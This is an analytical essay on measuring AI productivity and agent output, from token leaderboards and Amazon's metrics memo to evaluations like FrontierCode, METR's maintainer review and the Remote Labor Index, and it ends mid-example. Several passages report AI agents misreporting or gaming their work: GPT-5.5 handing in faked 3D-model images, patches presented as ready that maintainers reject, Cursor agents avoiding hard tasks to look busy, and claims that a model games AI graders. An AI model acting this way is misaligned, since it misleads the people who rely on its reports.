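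According to People Matters, an internal Amazon document on AI adoption had warned managers about this, citing Goodhart's law, but it also told teams to "set clear adoption and engagement targets".

### The case for counting tokens

A manager who buys a new tool has to find out whether anybody uses it. In *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, Conaway (2026) criticises the rankings but accepts that a team can't benefit from AI if it never tries it. Conaway writes for DORA, a Google research programme on what makes software teams successful, which found that about 30% of developers had little or no trust in AI's output. Some of them may never have given the tools a proper chance. Conaway adds that a record of heavy users can help a company find people with good methods they can teach their colleagues.

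Use is a direct measure of how many people have adopted a tool, but measuring adoption only requires counting those people, not how much each of them uses it. A developer who has already used AI this week can't raise the weekly share by leaving an agent running overnight. Someone can cheat a weekly target with one pointless prompt, which costs almost nothing, but leading a token ranking means continually using more tokens than everyone else. Amazon's 80% target was therefore a much safer way to encourage adoption than KiroRank.

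Some executives still defended the rankings. Infobae's *Amazon le pidió a sus ingenieros que dejen de usar tanta IA* (2026) describes the ranking at Writer, an AI company, where the top-ranked employees get applause on the office messaging system and sometimes a gift card. One employee used nearly 11 billion tokens in March, which cost more than $50,000. Writer's chief executive, May Habib, conceded that people could manipulate the measure and that some of the use was worthless, but she accepted this because she thought adopting AI was a matter of survival. Her position is coherent if the waste is small and temporary. Writer also sells AI, so it has a reason to be seen using a lot of it.

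Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, went further and said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 a year didn't use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. That would raise the cost of the engineer by half, so it would pay for itself if output rose by more than half. Huang expected tokens to make engineers ten times as productive, which would easily justify the spending. But he didn't explain why half of salary was the right amount, and Nvidia sells the chips that process the tokens, so it profits whether or not the engineer produces anything. For comparison, the company that doubled its pull requests was spending about $10,000 a year per developer on its main AI tool by April 2026.

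Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his own salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive as a result. If that is right, Meta pays twice as much for this engineer and gets each piece of work for between a fifth and two-fifths of the earlier cost. Heavy token use can go with high output, but Bosworth didn't say how he measured productivity, and he picked the best engineer he had. Someone who already knows what is worth building will find good uses for many tokens, while telling a weaker engineer to spend the same amount may only raise costs.

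Conaway's main objection is that tokens are an input and very easy to inflate. She cites reports of developers who ran agents on nonsense projects to stay above their company's average, and of others who kept their best prompts secret so that colleagues couldn't overtake them. Huang and Bosworth don't consider that a ranking meant to spread good methods can harm that aim by giving the people who have them a reason not to share.

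Conaway also repeats an estimate that teams with the biggest token budgets often get only slightly more done at ten times the cost. That estimate comes from a blog post, and most of her other evidence about the rankings comes from newsletters, podcasts and the press, so it is weaker than DORA's name might suggest. Still, she sensibly recommends looking at tokens by team or by use, and pairing measures of software delivery with the cost of each accepted change and the amount of code that has to be redone. According to Infobae, Brian Elliott, who runs the AI company Blitzy, criticised tokenmaxxing by comparing it to measuring revenue by the number of cold calls.

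### Salesforce's agentic work units

In February 2026 Salesforce, which sells business software and AI agents, introduced the "agentic work unit", which was supposed to fix the problem. Axios's *Salesforce takes on "tokenmaxxing"* (2026) describes it as a measure of output and impact, and Conaway welcomed it as a way to look at the impact delivered.

The definition doesn't support this. Salesforce's *The Agentic Work Unit* defines a unit as "one discrete task accomplished by an AI agent", and says this includes a prompt processed, a chain of reasoning completed or, most importantly, a tool invoked. These are steps in a piece of work. Salesforce accurately describes the measure as capturing "the breadth of activity" on its platform.

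Suppose a customer writes that a coffee machine arrived broken. A good agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the warranty and sends a replacement. If each prompt and each tool use counts as one unit, the agent scores four, for one prompt and three tool uses. A worse agent reads the message, looks up the wrong order, asks for the order number, reads the reply, looks again, checks the warranty, gives up and passes the case to a person. It scores five, for two prompts and three tool uses, which is higher than the score of the agent that solved the problem.

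Madhav Thattai, who runs Salesforce's AI business, told Axios that he could burn tokens by running endless loops in a coding agent "that led to nothing". This is a good argument against counting tokens, but the loops would also generate work units under the published definition, because each pass would process a prompt and probably invoke several tools.

The unit does improve on tokens in one way, because an agent can't raise it just by writing longer answers. Some of the steps may also be useful. Constellation Research's *Salesforce's Agentic Work Unit* (2026) lists updated records among the tasks, and a correct record is an output if another department relies on it. But the count doesn't show whether the record was correct.

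Salesforce told Axios that the measure uses a complex formula whose result is unique to each customer. Singapore Airlines, for example, uses it to track how long agents take to resolve customers' problems. That is useful to know, but an airline can measure it directly, without the formula. A formula that differs between customers would also make them hard to compare, and Axios pointed out that Salesforce designs the formula and decides what counts as a unit, without an outside audit.

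Salesforce first reported a total of 2.4 billion units, including 771 million in the latest quarter. Salesforce's *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?* gives a later total of 3.8 billion, including 1.6 billion in the following quarter. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since 2.4 billion plus 1.6 billion is 4 billion, and rounding doesn't explain the gap. They still show that customers are using Salesforce's agents more, which matters to its investors. Salesforce also reports that agents handle 96% of its own support cases without a person. A customer would learn more from that figure about what the agents achieved, provided that somebody also checks how many of those cases ended with the problem solved.

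### What companies did after the rankings closed

Cost was a major reason for the reaction against token counts. Companies are billed for pointless tokens, whereas a salesperson's pointless call wastes only time. ABC News's *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026) reports that Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain, told the Associated Press her clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. By July, companies were looking for software that sends easy questions to cheaper models.

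Microsoft gave each division a token budget from July, let employees see their own spending and made a cheaper model the default, according to Infobae. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, replaced its leaderboard with a "usage dashboard" and added automatic checks for agents that run out of control. These changes usefully limit waste, but they still manage an input, so a division can stay within its token budget without delivering anything.

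Amazon went further and counted deployments, meaning changes that reach software in use. The Decoder describes its measure, "normalized deployments", as a replacement for raw token counts that covers useful AI-generated code. Amazon was using this measure before the ranking closed. In *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a summary of a conference talk, Eva Knight and Bethany Otto of Amazon's cloud business describe it as the company's unit of software production. They balance it with "tension metrics", another term for paired indicators, such as the number of serious faults reported.

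Deployments are a much better measure than tokens because a deployed change is running, though customers may still ignore it. The fault count would show a rush of broken changes but not of useless ones.

In September 2026 Amazon sent its engineers a memo on how to judge their work, which it published in October. Tilo (2026) reports in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* that Amazon's engineering leaders called counts of tokens, AI adoption and code changes "deeply flawed" and warned that treating them as targets could add to costs and complexity. They said Amazon had sometimes relied on such counts because long-term results arrive late and are hard to attribute. The same difficulty led Grove to look at activity in performance reviews.

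They also decided to keep using the measures. They wrote that these had correlated well with the outputs that matter, that they expected this to continue for some time, and that engineers could properly consider the measures when thinking about their careers. The correlation may be real, but it doesn't show that a team would deliver more by using more AI. Teams whose work suits the tools will probably both use them more and gain more from them. Amazon partly allows for this in the memo, telling engineers that if AI doesn't help with their work, "that is a finding, not a failing". Goodhart's law is another reason for doubt, now that Amazon has told all its engineers that it relies on these measures.

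The memo gives managers better advice, which is to find out why the tenth of teams that use AI least do so, and to check whether the tenth that use it most have increased their delivery to match. With the second check, the sales manager would have seen the problem in April.

Business Today's *Amazon says using more AI does not make engineers more productive* reports that Marc Brooker, an engineer and vice president at Amazon's cloud business, looks at "feature velocity", which includes product launches and successful changes to running software. These are outputs, but counting them doesn't measure whether customers want the features. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop 'tokenmaxxing' to look productive* reports that Uber used up its 2026 budget for Claude Code by April, and that its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said a link between greater token use and useful features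 for customers was "not there yet". He may have meant that the features didn't exist, or that Uber couldn't tell which ones AI had helped to build.

### How far case reports can go

The Amazon employees who admitted cheating are good evidence that a token ranking can produce fake work, and their accounts show how it happens. A manager tells someone that they aren't using AI enough, the person finds that an automated prompt counts the same as a real one, and the score goes up. Kerr called this rewarding one thing while hoping for another. A few honest witnesses are enough to show that such cheating occurs, and these employees had little to gain by inventing a story that makes them look bad.

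The published reports can't show how common padding is. Reporters looked for people with something to say about the rankings, so they were unlikely to hear from employees who had used AI normally all spring. Padding could account for 1% or 40% of Meta's 60 trillion tokens, and the reports would look much the same. Infobae also mentions rankings at Disney, which covered about 4,800 technology staff, and at the investment firm Sequoia. The practice therefore looks widespread among technology companies, but we don't know how many of the people ranked were cheating.

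The Vietnam case is limited in a different way. Daddis had years of official reports, far more than any journalist had at Amazon, and could trace how the measures failed in particular operations. But there was only one such war, and the bad measures coincided with a confused strategy and an enemy who could choose when to fight, so it is impossible to tell from the records how much each contributed to the defeat.

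Amazon could get closer to an answer about its own ranking because it has records of tokens and deployments from before and after May. It could check whether token use fell when KiroRank closed while deployments carried on as before. But Treadwell asked staff to stop using AI for its own sake at about the same time, so it would be hard to tell how much of any fall came from his request.

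## Testing what AI agents deliver

A company that stops ranking its staff by how many tokens they use still has to find out whether its AI agents do useful work. The weakest evidence is the agent's own report that it has finished. Automated tests are better, and acceptance by someone who has to use or maintain the work is better still. The strongest evidence is that the work helped the people it was meant for.

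*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small coding task that separates these kinds of evidence. The open-source program jsonschema prints warnings from many places in its code. The agent must write one function, LOG_WARNING, that puts "warning:" in front of a message and always sends it to the error output, the channel programs use to report problems. It must then use this function for every warning in the program.

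Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 consistently did this in a way that works but that the project's maintainers wouldn't accept. For warnings that run to several lines, the model used the new LOG_WARNING function for the first line and wrote the others directly to the error output. Users see the same text as they would if every line used the function. But if somebody later changes LOG_WARNING to send warnings to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest will stay on the screen.

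| Evidence | What it would mean for this task | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | The agent says that every warning uses the new function | It may have missed some |
| Automated tests | The warnings print correctly | Long warnings may use the function only for their first line |
| A maintainer's acceptance | The change is fit to join the project | Users may ignore the warnings |
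| Effect in use | Users make fewer of the mistakes they are warned about | Something else may have caused the improvement |

### What an agent's report is worth

An agent's report is weak evidence of what it achieved because the same agent did the work. If it overlooked warnings while changing code, it will probably overlook them again when it writes its summary.

Handing in work is also a kind of report, since it implies that the work is ready. METR (2026) examined patches, or sets of code changes, that five AI models had written for 95 real problems in open-source projects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, handed in patches that passed the tests for about a third of the problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in autumn 2025, did so for about two-thirds, which means that even its patches failed about a third of the time.

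Both models are old, and these claims are only implied. An agent might submit a patch and say that part of it doesn't work, which would be an honest and useful report.

Some false reports are hard to spot. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 新智元, describes a test of freelance jobs in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 handed in faked images of a 3D model. Reviewers could discover this only by opening the model and inspecting its shape.

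An agent's report is still worth reading, because reading it takes almost no time and can make checking faster. A good report lists the files the agent changed, the tests it ran and anything it left undone, so somebody can check each item.

### Patches that passed the tests

METR's 95 problems came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs and requests from real projects, with automated tests. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects to judge whether patches that passed these tests were good enough to merge. They reviewed 296 AI patches, most of which had passed, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, without being told which were which.

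| | AI patches that passed the tests | Human patches |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers would merge the patch | Just under 40% | 68% |
| Maintainers thought it at least 80% of the way there | Just under 60% | About 85% |

(The AI figures are calculated from METR's averages for the five models.)

The maintainers turned down nearly a third of the human patches, although their own projects had accepted all of them. METR therefore scores each model's merge rate as a percentage of the human rate. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, which is half the human rate, its adjusted score is 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were 24 percentage points below the test scores, and METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

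That estimate is very rough, because the 68% comes from only 47 patches. The true rate could easily be 55% or 80%, and METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted share of passing patches that maintainers would reject is about 30% if the true rate is 55%, and about half if it is 80%.

Some of the rejected patches were just badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else in the program or didn't properly fix the problem, which is more serious. Tests check only the cases somebody thought to include, so a patch can pass all of them and still be wrong.

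Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request check one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that works just as well. METR assumed this never happened. Maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 of the problems and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for one of them, so the assumption probably made little difference here.

The review was also harder on the AI models than normal work would be. Each had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, and it doesn't treat the results as a limit on what the models can do.

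### How FrontierCode grades a change

Asking maintainers to read every patch is slow and expensive. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tries to capture their judgement in a test called FrontierCode. More than 20 experienced developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. They also wrote down their requirements for merging a change.

Lu and colleagues explain that the grading combines several checks. Ordinary tests check whether the program behaves correctly, and other checks cover the project's build and style rules. The grading also limits which files a patch can touch and how much it can change. A language model assesses qualities that are hard to test, such as readability.

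FrontierCode also checks the agent's own tests by running them on the original program, where they should fail. If a test for the new warnings passes before LOG_WARNING exists, it isn't testing the change.

Some criteria are "blockers", which a maintainer would insist on. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets. Opus 4.8's patch for the warning task would score zero, because using the function properly for long warnings is a blocker.

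Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) describes a harder version of FrontierCode that has 43% more blockers per task and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a similar part, a thorough agent fixes both.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November. Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the new version. The table also includes the announcement's other scores, as reported in Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade* and Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2*.

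| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4% |

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, eight days later. OpenAI says Sol came within half a percentage point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost per task (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

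Fable 5.2's 49.1% is a score, not the share of its patches that a maintainer would merge. The score also drops when a patch meets every blocker but misses some lesser criteria, so at least 49.1% of the patches cleared the blockers. If those patches met 80% of the criteria on average, for example, about 61% of all the patches would have cleared the blockers.

FrontierCode is still a proxy for acceptance, because maintainers don't read each patch. Its standard may also be higher than the projects' own. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's model answer differs from the change the project merged, and its reviewers often found subtle faults in the originals. Cognition sensibly keeps the tasks private so that AI companies can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from judging whether the blockers are reasonable.

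### Freelance jobs that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index applies an acceptance test to paid work. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the index from 240 real projects by freelancers on the job site Upwork. The projects cover fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. A typical project took a professional 11.5 hours, and together the projects were worth more than $144,000.

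An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Human reviewers compare its work with what a professional delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main result is the share of projects that pass.

新智元 gives the results from the launch in October 2025 to July 2026. The numbers of projects below are worked out from the percentages.

| System | Accepted | Number of projects |
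|---|---|---|
| Manus (the best in October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 of 240 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.2% | 10 of 240 |
| GPT-5.5 (July 2026) | 6.3% | 15 of 240 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (July 2026) | 8.3% | 20 of 240 |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 16.1% | 35 of 218 |

US export controls interrupted the test of Fable 5 before the model had tried the last 22 projects. Even if it had failed all of them, it would have scored 14.6%, well ahead of the others.

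The best score rose more than sixfold in about eight months, but some of the increase came from a better set-up. In the July tests, a second AI agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would. It opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back if it found problems. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project because its tokens cost more, while the others had $50.

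If Fable 5 had spent its maximum budget of $150 on every project, each accepted project would have cost about $930, because a client who only wanted finished work would also have to count the money spent on failures. The projects were worth about $600 each on average. The real cost was probably lower, since Fable 5 may not have spent the maximum every time.

The Center for AI Safety also tested whether AI could replace the human reviewers. The AI judges ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, but they overestimated GPT-5.5's acceptance rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. Judging a 3D model properly requires opening it in the right software and inspecting it, and the judges had about as much trouble with this as the agents did. AI reviewers can therefore help improve work even if they aren't reliable enough to certify it.

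This could get worse as agents learn what AI judges reward. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. That is one commentator's impression, but Goodhart's law would predict it. FrontierCode also uses an AI grader, though ordinary tests do much of its checking. It was tested with deliberately bad solutions to find and close loopholes that would let them score well.

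An employer's standard can be stricter than a client's, and a model can do most of what a job requires and still produce work its employer can't use. The research organisation Epoch AI gave models some of its regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results as it would judge its staff's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

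### How long a task the agent can finish

METR's time horizon is another measure of an agent's ability. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes at a set success rate, usually 50%. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

To estimate it, researchers give the model many tasks of different lengths and fit a curve to its successes and failures. You can write the curve as:

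odds of success = (T ÷ t)ᵏ

Here t is the time a person needs, T is the model's time horizon, and k is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so when t = T the odds are 1, a 50% chance of success. Suppose T is 60 minutes and k is 1. On a 15-minute task the odds are 4, an 80% chance of success. On a four-hour task they are ¼, a 20% chance. The model therefore has a time horizon of an hour at 50% but only 15 minutes at 80%, and the second figure is more useful to somebody who needs reliable work.

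The result also depends on who decides what counts as success. METR calculated time horizons from maintainers' decisions as well as from the tests.

| Model | 50% time horizon, by tests | 50% time horizon, by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
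| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The individual figures are uncertain, because most of the tasks were of similar length and METR had to extend the curves beyond its data. METR is confident only that horizons are much longer when tests judge the work than when maintainers do. The table covers models from 2024 and 2025, so it is a poor guide to what current models can do.

The time horizon is different from how long the agent itself runs. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* describes MirrorCode, a test by Epoch AI and METR in which a model has to rebuild a whole program without seeing its code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. The researchers think a person would need between 2 and 17 weeks. One run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, but it presumably failed,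 because no model rebuilt any of the largest programs.

The 14-hour run achieved far more than the one that lasted 33 times as long. Running time measures activity, and an agent can raise it by being slow or getting stuck. The time a person would need for the same task is a better guide to how much work the agent did, though the estimate of 2 to 17 weeks is imprecise. The failed attempts at the largest programs still achieved something, since models that fail a MirrorCode task typically pass at least 90% of its tests.

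A time horizon measured on programming tasks may not apply to the rest of a company's work. Programming tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI, but 新智元 reports that this pattern did not hold on the Remote Labor Index. An agent that can do programming work that takes people weeks may fail at a job an animator could finish quickly.

### The case against strict acceptance

A strict acceptance test can make an agent look less useful than it is. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, so a rejection partly reflects who reviewed the patch. Standards also vary between projects: the adjusted gap between tests and maintainers was 18 percentage points for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, but 43 for pytest, a testing tool. A company with its own code and conventions could get a different result from either.

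A rejected draft can also save work. A maintainer could probably repair Opus 4.8's patch for the warning task in a few minutes, but FrontierCode gives it the same score as an empty file.

In an invented example, a maintainer needs 60 minutes to write a change herself and 10 minutes to review an agent's draft. Suppose 40% of the drafts are ready to merge, 20% need another 20 minutes of repairs and 40% are useless, so that she has to write the change after all. These shares are close to METR's figures for patches that had passed the tests. Her average time per change is:

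10 + (0.2 × 20) + (0.4 × 60) = 38 minutes

She saves 22 minutes per change with the agent, even though she rejects 60% of its drafts. But if each review takes 35 minutes, the average time per change rises to 63 minutes, and she would do better without the agent. A company therefore can't tell from an acceptance rate whether an agent saves time unless it also knows how long people spend on reviews and repairs.

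How strict a test should be depends mainly on whether someone will check the agent's work. A programmer who reads every line can make good use of an agent that is right 40% of the time, but a client who can't read a building plan needs one that is nearly always right. The Remote Labor Index is the right kind of test for that client.

### Whether the work helps anyone

Even work that deserves acceptance may not benefit users. After developers adopted AI, the number of releases rose much less than the amount of code, and total use of new apps didn't rise.

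One of jsonschema's warnings appears when a user is about to remove the identifiers from a schema, a file that describes how data should be laid out. There is only one legitimate reason to do this. The change has helped if fewer people now remove identifiers by mistake, but the project would need many users, and some way of seeing their mistakes, to detect such a small effect. Mant and Hicks had the same difficulty with hospital deaths. For most small pieces of work, a careful maintainer's approval is the best evidence anyone can reasonably get.

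Larger projects can have effects that are easy to measure. Mint reports that Fable 5.2 helped Anthropic move an important service from the programming language Python to Rust, after which the service started about 26 times faster. This is a real benefit, though Anthropic chose the example and sells the model. Rust programs also tend to start faster than Python ones, so a rewrite by people might have achieved the same speed. The agent's contribution was to make the rewrite cheaper, and to measure that, Anthropic would need to know how much it would have cost for its engineers to do the work without the agent.

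## AI projects described by their size, and what they produced

AI companies often describe their biggest projects by how many agents took part, how long they ran and how much they wrote. To find out what a project achieved, you often have to rely on outsiders who have tried the result.

### A web browser in a million lines

In January 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor, announced that AI agents had built a web browser from scratch. In the company's own account, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin reports that hundreds of agents worked for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Cursor's agents used trillions of tokens. The post includes a picture of the browser but no test results.

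Lin acknowledges that adding agents can achieve little. In Cursor's first set-up, all agents had equal status and had to lock a task before starting it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for locks. Cursor then replaced the locks, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so they stayed busy for long periods without making progress. Cursor got better results when some agents planned the work and others carried it out.

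Outsiders soon noticed that the project's automated checks were failing and that it had no instructions for building the browser. Cursor added instructions within days. The programmer Simon Willison followed them on a Mac and got a working browser window, as he reports in a blog post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026). Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. His own site was legible, though a closing quotation mark appeared several times.

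Willison (2026) then interviewed Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the browser, and describes the demonstration in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*. The browser loaded pages from Wikipedia, CNN and the code site GitHub, a little slowly. It couldn't run JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, because one of the agents had switched it off while others were still building that part.

The browser wasn't written entirely from scratch either. It used existing software to draw graphics (Skia) and arrange text (HarfBuzz), which is common. It also used Taffy to work out where the parts of a page should go, which is a large part of what a browser does. Lin said the agents had picked these libraries, and that he had never told them how much they had to write themselves. One agent brought in QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, to avoid waiting for the agents writing a new one.

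Some of the activity figures don't fit together. Lin recalled that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak and making, he believed, thousands of commits an hour. The whole project had slightly fewer than 30,000 commits, which would take just under 15 hours at 2,000 an hour, so the agents can't have kept up this rate for anything like a week.

During the interview, Lin also showed a live screen for one group of agents, which was working on how the browser styles pages. After almost 46 hours, the group had finished 232 tasks. It had sent the models 12.9 billion tokens and received 0.5 billion back, or about 58 million tokens per finished task. The number of finished tasks is a weak measure of output, because other agents had set the tasks.

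Cursor didn't claim that the browser was ready to use. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that it "kind of works", and one of its engineers told Goldman (*Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, 2026) that he wouldn't delete Chrome for it. Lin said that Cursor had built it to learn how to coordinate many agents, and had never intended people to use it. By that standard, the project's main output was the advice in his post, such as separating planners from workers. This may be useful to a company that wants to run hundreds of agents.

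### One person, one agent and three days

A developer known as embedding-shapes was so annoyed by the publicity that they built a browser too, using a single agent. In *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, Willison (2026) tried the browser on the same site.

| | Cursor's browser | The one-agent browser |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Hundreds, with a peak of about 2,000 | 1 |
| Length of the work | Close to a week for the longest run | 3 days |
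| Human direction | None during a run | One developer throughout |
| Code | 1 million to 1.6 million lines | 20,000 lines |
| Existing software used | Skia, HarfBuzz, Taffy, QuickJS | The operating system's image and text software |
| Willison's site | Mostly correct, with a repeated quotation mark | Everything in the right place, with a missing image |

Cursor's agents wrote 50 to 80 times as much code, but on this page it is hard to say which browser was better. Willison had thought a project like this would need millions of lines and an elaborate system of agents, but he changed his mind.

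But one page is a very small test. Cursor's browser also handled several large sites, and it contained much of the groundwork for running JavaScript. A real browser needs a lot of code for features most pages never use, so some of the extra million lines may have been worth having. A fair comparison would run both programs through the conformance suites, large public sets of tests that check whether a browser follows web standards.

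Cursor's agents ran without anyone steering them, whereas a skilled engineer directed the single agent for three days, having already seen that agents could build a browser. The small project therefore shows that a basic browser doesn't need a million lines of code, but it doesn't show that one unguided agent can replace hundreds.

Cursor had other projects under way. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems* lists an imitation of Excel with 12,000 commits and 1.6 million lines of code, and a Windows 7 emulator with 14,600 commits and 1.2 million lines. You can't tell from these figures whether either program works.

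Lin gives better evidence for two smaller pieces of work. Agents spent over three weeks moving Cursor's own code from one web framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed the early automated checks but still needed careful review. Another agent made video rendering in a forthcoming product 25 times faster, and Cursor had already merged that change. The faster rendering is the most convincing result in the post, and Lin doesn't mention how many lines of code it took.

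### The enzyme search

In September 2026 Anthropic announced the first results from a new biology laboratory. About 950 agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found what Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) calls a novel enzyme system. Biologists first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, as an odd series of repeats in DNA, and later turned it into a tool for editing genes.

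The agents were looking for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that they examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes and narrowed them to about 3,500 candidates, then to 20. An agent noticed a long array of evenly spaced repeats beside the gene for one enzyme, which is found in viruses that infect bacteria. Biologists already knew about the enzyme, but Anthropic presented the array and a neighbouring gene as new.

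The search was smaller than 950 agents running for 21 hours suggests. It used about 210 million tokens, which Meta's top token user got through every 32 minutes on average. At $5 per million tokens, the price used earlier for Meta, the tokens would have cost about $1,050. Each agent averaged roughly 8,000 words per hour, which a model can read in well under a minute. The agents probably spent most of the time waiting for their search software, or worked for only part of the 21 hours.

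None of this counts against the finding, since it is better to make a discovery with fewer resources. By Anthropic's own estimate, an experienced scientist would need weeks or months for the same analysis. If that is right, the time saved is large.

Anthropic's scientists then did the laboratory work and found that the virus's repeats produce a set of short RNAs. The array is therefore probably more than leftover DNA, but they didn't know what the system does. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN report published by Scripps News in October, quotes Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota, who called the results very interesting but preliminary and said they didn't demonstrate gene editing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the company suspected a new gene-editing mechanism, and shares in gene-editing companies fell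 soon after the announcement.

One of the 20 candidates led to the announcement. To judge how good the agents are at finding promising systems, a biologist would also want to know how the other 19 turned out.

### Whether the find was new

Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same system for four years. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (*The Irish Times*, 2026, reprinted from *The New York Times*) reports that he first came across the enzymes in 2022. A company he had advised included them in a patent filing in 2023. Mestre said his team had also identified the RNA array and the associated protein more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed that he and others had known about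 the systems for years.

Anthropic replied that it wasn't aware of any *published* description of the system. Mestre hadn't published his, so both can be right. Anthropic's report made public something only a few specialists had known.

It is harder to judge how much credit the agents deserve. Mestre had shared drafts and data with Claude while using it for his research, and worried that Anthropic had trained later models on them. Anthropic denied training Claude on users' conversations, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that it used his work. Mestre told CNN he thought it more plausible that people had guided the search to a greater degree than "autonomous discovery" suggests.

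Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five example enzymes and didn't describe their exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist in Texas, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors were senior molecular biologists and that its lead author used to work for one of the inventors of CRISPR gene editing. Such people might include a useful hint in a prompt without intending to. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing the prompts and the agents' records.

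If the agents did find the system on their own, Mestre's complaint is good evidence of their judgement, because a specialist had independently thought the same system worth years of work. The complaint isn't evidence that the system is useful, however. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

### A proof that doesn't depend on the effort behind it

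In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its research system had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a question about quantum computers open since 2008. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day.

The conjecture matters because it is about how much faster a quantum computer can answer a yes-or-no question about a long, random string of 0s and 1s. Researchers measure speed here by how many times the computer has to look at the string. An ordinary computer reads one bit per look, while a quantum computer can spread one look over many bits. When the string has a hidden pattern, the quantum computer can need exponentially fewer looks. If the conjecture is true, a quantum computer can't save that many looks on random strings.

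Earlier researchers had shown that after T looks, the quantum computer's chance of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can therefore imitate it by estimating the polynomial from a few bits. PSI gives a small example with four bits:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

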